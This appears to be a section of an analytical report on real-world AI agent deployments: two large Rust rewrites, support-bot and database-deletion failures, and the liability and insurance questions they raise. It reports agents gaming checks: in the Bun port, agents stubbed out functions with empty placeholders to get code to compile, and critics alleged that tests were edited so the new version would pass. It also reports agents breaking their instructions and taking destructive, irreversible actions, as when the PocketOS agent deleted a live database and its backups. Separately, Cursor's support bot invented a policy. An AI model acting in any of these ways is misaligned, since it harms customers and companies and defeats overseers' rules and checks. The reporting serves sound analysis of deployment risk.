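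The largest change after May was in customer support teams' share of classified AI spending, which rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. Kharazian suggests these teams may be running customer service chatbots. That would be closer to delegation than most coding is, because a customer may read the chatbot's reply before any employee does. Spending is so concentrated that a few large firms could have caused much of the increase. METR's record probably didn't cause it, since its tasks come mostly from software and Kharazian thinks support work suits cheaper, faster models better than the most capable ones. Falling prices are a more plausible explanation.

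## Individual deployments, and who pays for an agent's errors

Support teams had the largest rise in their share of AI spending between June and October, and they also had one of the best-known agent failures. Spending data cannot show why one deployment succeeds and another fails, but accounts of individual projects sometimes can. The best-documented successes are two rewrites of existing software.

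### Two rewrites

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code. Developers download it more than 22 million times a month, and Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025, uses it to run Claude Code. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust because Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that made Bun crash. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner describes giving the job of porting 535,496 lines of code to a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, which he calls a Mythos-class model. METR published its record and Pethokoukis published his essay during the port, which ran from 3 to 14 May 2026.

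Sumner made the main decisions himself. He chose to translate the whole program at once and keep its structure as close to the original as possible. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, had Claude write the answers up as a guide, and tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each change, one agent wrote the code and at least two others looked for faults in it without seeing the writer's reasoning. Sumner monitored the agents for most of the 11 days. When something went wrong, he usually changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

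Agents disrupted each other's work by running commands that reset shared files. When Sumner asked for code that would compile, they replaced some of the troublesome functions with empty placeholders. He stopped both behaviors with new instructions.

Bun's existing tests, which make over a million checks, made the result much easier to verify. They are written in TypeScript, so the same tests could run against both the old version and the new one. Sumner merged the new code only after every test passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed that the tests were really running. The tests still missed at least 19 new faults, which the team has since fixed. One came from an instruction placed inside a check that Rust leaves out of finished builds, so the program worked for developers who were debugging it but failed for some users. The new version also fixed 128 bugs found in the old one.

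Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports that critics said some tests had changed so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner reports that no tests were skipped or deleted, which does not rule out edits. Better evidence for the Rust version is that Claude Code has run on it since 17 June. The programmer Simon Willison found traces of it in his own copy of Claude Code. Anthropic benefits from a good story about its model, but it would have suffered if its own coding product had broken.

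The port used about $165,000 of computing at Anthropic's customer prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year, which comes to roughly $600,000 at the cost model's $100 an hour. But he also says the team would never have done it by hand. The realistic alternative was to keep fixing memory bugs one at a time.

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, took a more gradual approach. Microsoft engineer Stephen Toub used agents to move the software that runs GitHub's Copilot agent from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. The work took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests (proposed changes), according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). Toub replaced one component at a time, and the team shipped 135 releases along the way, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026). Existing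 end-to-end tests, which check the whole program as a user would experience it, ran against the new code throughout, according to *Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026).

Toub put the cost at about $120,000 in tokens and three weeks of his own time. That excludes the time his colleagues spent reviewing the work and building the connections to other software. GitHub promoted the project as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, calls this true in a narrow sense and notes that no human read all 800,000 lines. GitHub therefore relied on tests for at least part of the code in a product it sells.

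Toub estimates in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) that the rewrite would once have taken a whole team a year or two. Much like Sumner, he says a rewrite of this size was unaffordable before agents. Companies may therefore give agents work that would otherwise go undone before giving them work that employees already do. If the attempt fails, they can keep the old software and lose only what they spent on trying.

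Both projects, like Google's translations into Rust, had an old program to compare the new one with, though Engineer's Codex warns that agents can still miss the old one's hidden behaviour. New products are harder because people often discover what they want only by trying things out. The two rewrites are therefore strong evidence that agents can finish very large jobs, but weaker evidence that they can do jobs whose goal is still unclear.

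### Deployments that went wrong

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, used an AI agent called Sam to answer support questions. In April 2025 Sam told customers about a policy that did not exist, which limited a subscription to one device. Customers cancelled and complained on the forum Hacker News before the company corrected the answer, as Sonnenfeld, Henriques and colleagues (2026) recount in *Your trusted advocate or your rebellious Frankenstein*. Cursor has not published the cost. Michael Truell, one of its founders, apologised and said the company had refunded the customer who first complained. He also promised to label AI answers to support emails, which warns customers to be careful but does not make the answers more accurate.

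Commonwealth Bank of Australia made a different kind of mistake. Its main error was misjudging how many people it would still need after introducing a voice bot. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs, and said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said that calls were in fact rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted that it had not considered everything relevant, and let the affected staff keep their jobs. Olson blames the rollout for the surge in calls. The public record does not establish whether the bot gave bad answers or resolved fewer calls than managers had expected.

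The clearest case of damage to data in 2026 happened at PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car rental firms. On 24 April, Cursor's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds with a single request to the hosting provider, Railway. Some rental firms could not find records for customers collecting their cars, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

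Early reports described three months of lost data, but PocketOS recovered its data two days later, according to Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company*. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* reports that PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said Cursor's built-in rules and the project's own rules had both failed. Both sets of rules were written instructions, and the agent still had the access it needed to break them. Crane did not put a figure on the loss. He contacted lawyers and blamed the industry for connecting agents to live systems before building adequate safeguards.

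Newer models have had similar accidents. In July, Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's live database for a test copy and destroyed it, and backups restored only part of the data, according to Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that an agent with access to a production server erased a finished season.

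### What separates the cases

One hypothesis is that agents succeed where it is easy to check their work automatically and undo their mistakes, and fail where their errors reach customers or live systems before they are caught. The table shows how well this fits the five best-documented cases.

| Case | Check before the work took effect | Could the company undo an error? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
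| Bun | Over a million automatic checks, AI reviewers, one engineer | Yes, the old version remained available | 19 known new faults, all fixed |
| GitHub | Existing tests and colleagues' review | Yes, one component at a time | In production, with releases throughout |
| Cursor's support bot | None reported | Only partly, since some customers had left | Cancellations and an apology |
| Commonwealth Bank | Managers' forecast of calls | Yes, it kept the staff | Reversed 45 job cuts |
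| PocketOS | Written instructions to the agent | Yes, but only after two days | Disrupted service for rental firms |

The hypothesis fits all five reasonably well, and one detail of the Bun port supports it further. About two minutes after Sumner set his agents to work on the full set of files, they began running destructive commands, as the PocketOS agent did. Sumner's agents could reach only working copies of the code, so he lost little and restarted them with an instruction never to use those commands. PocketOS's agent broke similar instructions. When Sumner later ran tests that could overload the machine, he decided they needed "stronger isolation than 'please'" and used the operating system to limit memory and processing. The machine still crashed several times, but the crashes didn't affect any customers.

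An agent's closeness to customers explains less about the risk of its mistakes than it seems to. Sonnenfeld and colleagues, at Yale's Chief Executive Leadership Institute, sort deployments by how directly they affect customers and how easily a company can reverse a mistake. They consider agents that work in the background the safest, but the PocketOS agent worked in the background, and its mistake still left people at rental counters without a reservation. The housebuilder Lennar's agent talks to customers directly, recommending homes and scheduling appointments, but a wrong appointment is easy to change, and Sonnenfeld and colleagues count the agent as a success.

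Agents can work on live systems without a person checking every action if each mistake is cheap enough. At the logistics company C.H. Robinson, for example, 30 agents handle over 318,000 shipment tracking updates a month. Sonnenfeld and colleagues calculate that an error rate of 0.5% would affect about 1,600 shipments. If each error cost $10, the company would lose $16,000 a month, which it could easily accept. At the cost model's $50,000 an error, it would lose about $80 million a month.

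Cheap automatic checks also vary in quality. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) describes three levels of AI code review that GitHub sells. The cheapest had a median cost of $0.19 and caught an estimated 57% of issues, while the most thorough cost $7.90 and caught 67%. For a change with one fault, the most thorough review is worth the extra money if the fault would cost more than about $77. It still misses a third of issues, compared with 10% for the reviewer in the cost model. On a separate benchmark with the same budget, reviewers based on two companies' models caught 66.2% of critical bugs, compared with 61.3% for the best setup using one model. That small gain suggests that different models miss many of the same bugs.

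Even in software, checking can take most of the time when there is no test suite. In a study by the security company Forescout, also described by Help Net Security, automated analysis of networking software took about 10 hours and produced 312 possible vulnerabilities. Researchers then spent about 80 hours confirming 99 of them. Sumner would have faced a similar problem if Bun had no tests.

At PocketOS, though, checking would have taken little effort. A confirmation step before any deletion, or a login that could not delete backups, would probably have prevented the damage. The agent made the mistake, but the company and its suppliers had no safeguard in place to stop it. This is a simple case of the organisational explanation, which applies here even though PocketOS, if anything, trusted its agent too much.

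All these cases are public partly because someone wanted to publicize them. Microsoft sells Copilot and Anthropic sells Claude, so both benefit from reports of successful rewrites, and a company that abandons a rewrite has little reason to announce it. Engineer's Codex also lists AI-assisted conversions at companies that do not mainly sell AI, including Asana and Airbnb, which used AI for long-delayed updates to their tests. Those projects also started from existing software, which makes the pattern a little more convincing.

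Failures attract attention for other reasons, such as an agent's apology after deleting a database. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells protection against such damage. The cases are useful for working out how failures happen, but companies cannot use them, or IBM's count of incidents, to estimate how likely a failure is.

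### Courts and customers

Cursor could correct its bot's invented policy, but a customer who has lost money may also want compensation. The best-known ruling on such compensation concerns Air Canada. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about discounted fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that passengers could claim the discount after buying a ticket, but according to another page of the airline's website, they could not claim it after travelling. Air Canada refused to pay and argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's answer.

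In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument. It held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's answers, and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The ruling does not bind other courts, but it relies on ordinary negligence law, and a bank or retailer would also have trouble explaining why customers should trust one part of its website and not another.

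Warnings can affect whether a company is liable for its AI's errors. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI against Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. OpenAI had warned users about errors, and the journalist who received the answer did not believe it. Air Canada, by contrast, offered its chatbot as a source of information about its own fares. A company could attach equally strong warnings to its support bot, but the bot would be much less useful to customers if they had to verify every answer.

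Courts may also hold the supplier responsible. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a job applicant could pursue discrimination claims against Workday, which sells software that employers use to screen applications. The judge accepted, at that early stage, that Workday might count as the employers' agent. This theory would not release the employer, so it offers limited reassurance to a company deciding whether to delegate work to AI.

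### What suppliers promise

A company that compensates a customer for an agent's error might try to recover the money from the firm that supplied the model. In 2025, the standard business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic made this difficult. They did not guarantee accurate output, they excluded most indirect losses, such as lost profits, and they generally capped the supplier's liability at what the company had paid it over the previous 12 months. Large companies can sometimes negotiate better terms.

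The cap matters most to companies that spend little on AI but use it for something important. Median spending in Ramp's October data was $16.32 per employee a month, or about $19,600 a year for a company with 100 employees. If all of that went to one supplier and an agent's error cost $50,000, the company would bear at least $30,400 of the loss. It might recover nothing if the loss came from cancelled orders, which the supplier could call indirect.

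Deciding who pays is harder still when a failure involves several suppliers. At PocketOS, Anthropic supplied the model, Cursor supplied the agent, and Railway ran the system that accepted the deletion request. PocketOS had chosen to connect them. Each company could argue that another should have prevented the loss, and a small company may spend more on the dispute than it could recover.

### How insurers responded in 2025 and 2026

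Many older business insurance policies did not mention AI, which left it unclear whether they covered an agent's mistakes. Insurers began to clarify this, often by excluding such mistakes. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that cover directors' decisions and professional errors. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had sought regulators' permission to offer policies with AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use its own.

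Other insurers do cover AI systems. Munich Re has insured their performance since 2018, and in 2025 Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses caused by the errors of chatbots and other AI tools. Armilla's policy pays if a system performs worse than it did when the insurer assessed it. A support bot that fell from 95% correct answers to 85% might qualify, but one that had always been right 85% of the time would not. A company with this kind of cover therefore still bears the losses from errors it knew to expect.

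### Why better models leave the burden in place

A more accurate model makes losses rarer but does not change who pays for them. Moffatt's claim would still have succeeded if Air Canada's chatbot had answered 99,999 other questions correctly. Companies may also give more accurate agents more work. If the error rate falls by 90% and the number of jobs grows tenfold, the expected number of errors stays the same.

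For many companies this hardly matters. A large retailer that loses $50,000 once in 10,000 jobs pays an average of $5 a job, which it can treat as a running cost. It matters more to a small company that one error could ruin, or to a manager whose career would suffer even if the company recovered. A benchmark record is least likely to persuade them, because it suggests a disaster is less likely without showing by how much, and they would still be answerable for it.

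The optimistic reply is that prices and contracts adjust as insurers learn how often agents fail. By the same arithmetic as for METR's 99% horizon, an agent that completes 300 jobs without a serious error could still have a failure rate of 1%, so an insurer covering a $50,000 loss has to allow for an expected cost of up to $500 a job. After 30,000 jobs without an error, that figure falls to $5. The insurer can then charge far less because it has more evidence, even though the agent has not improved. Agents' software can record every action, so this evidence could accumulate much faster than records of employees' mistakes.

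Insurance for computer attacks offers some precedent. Insurers added exclusions for data breaches to general liability policies in 2014, while a separate market for cyber insurance grew. AI suppliers have also changed their terms under pressure from customers, with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic agreeing in 2023 or soon after to defend business customers against certain copyright claims over AI output. They could make similar promises about agents' errors once they can estimate the cost. But those errors depend partly on what each customer lets an agent do, whereas copyright claims depend mainly on how the supplier trained its model.

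A company that replaces its agent's model after 30,000 jobs without an error cannot assume that the old record still applies, even if the new model scores higher on every benchmark. Insurers might still give the company part of its discount if its tests, permissions and backups stay the same, which would reward the precautions that helped in the Bun and GitHub rewrites.

A single model may also make the same mistake at thousands of companies at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not 10,000 simultaneous losses caused by a fault in one AI product. Insurers would learn little about the chance of such an event from years of small, unrelated claims. They could cap their total payout for any one model, but companies would then bear any losses above the cap.
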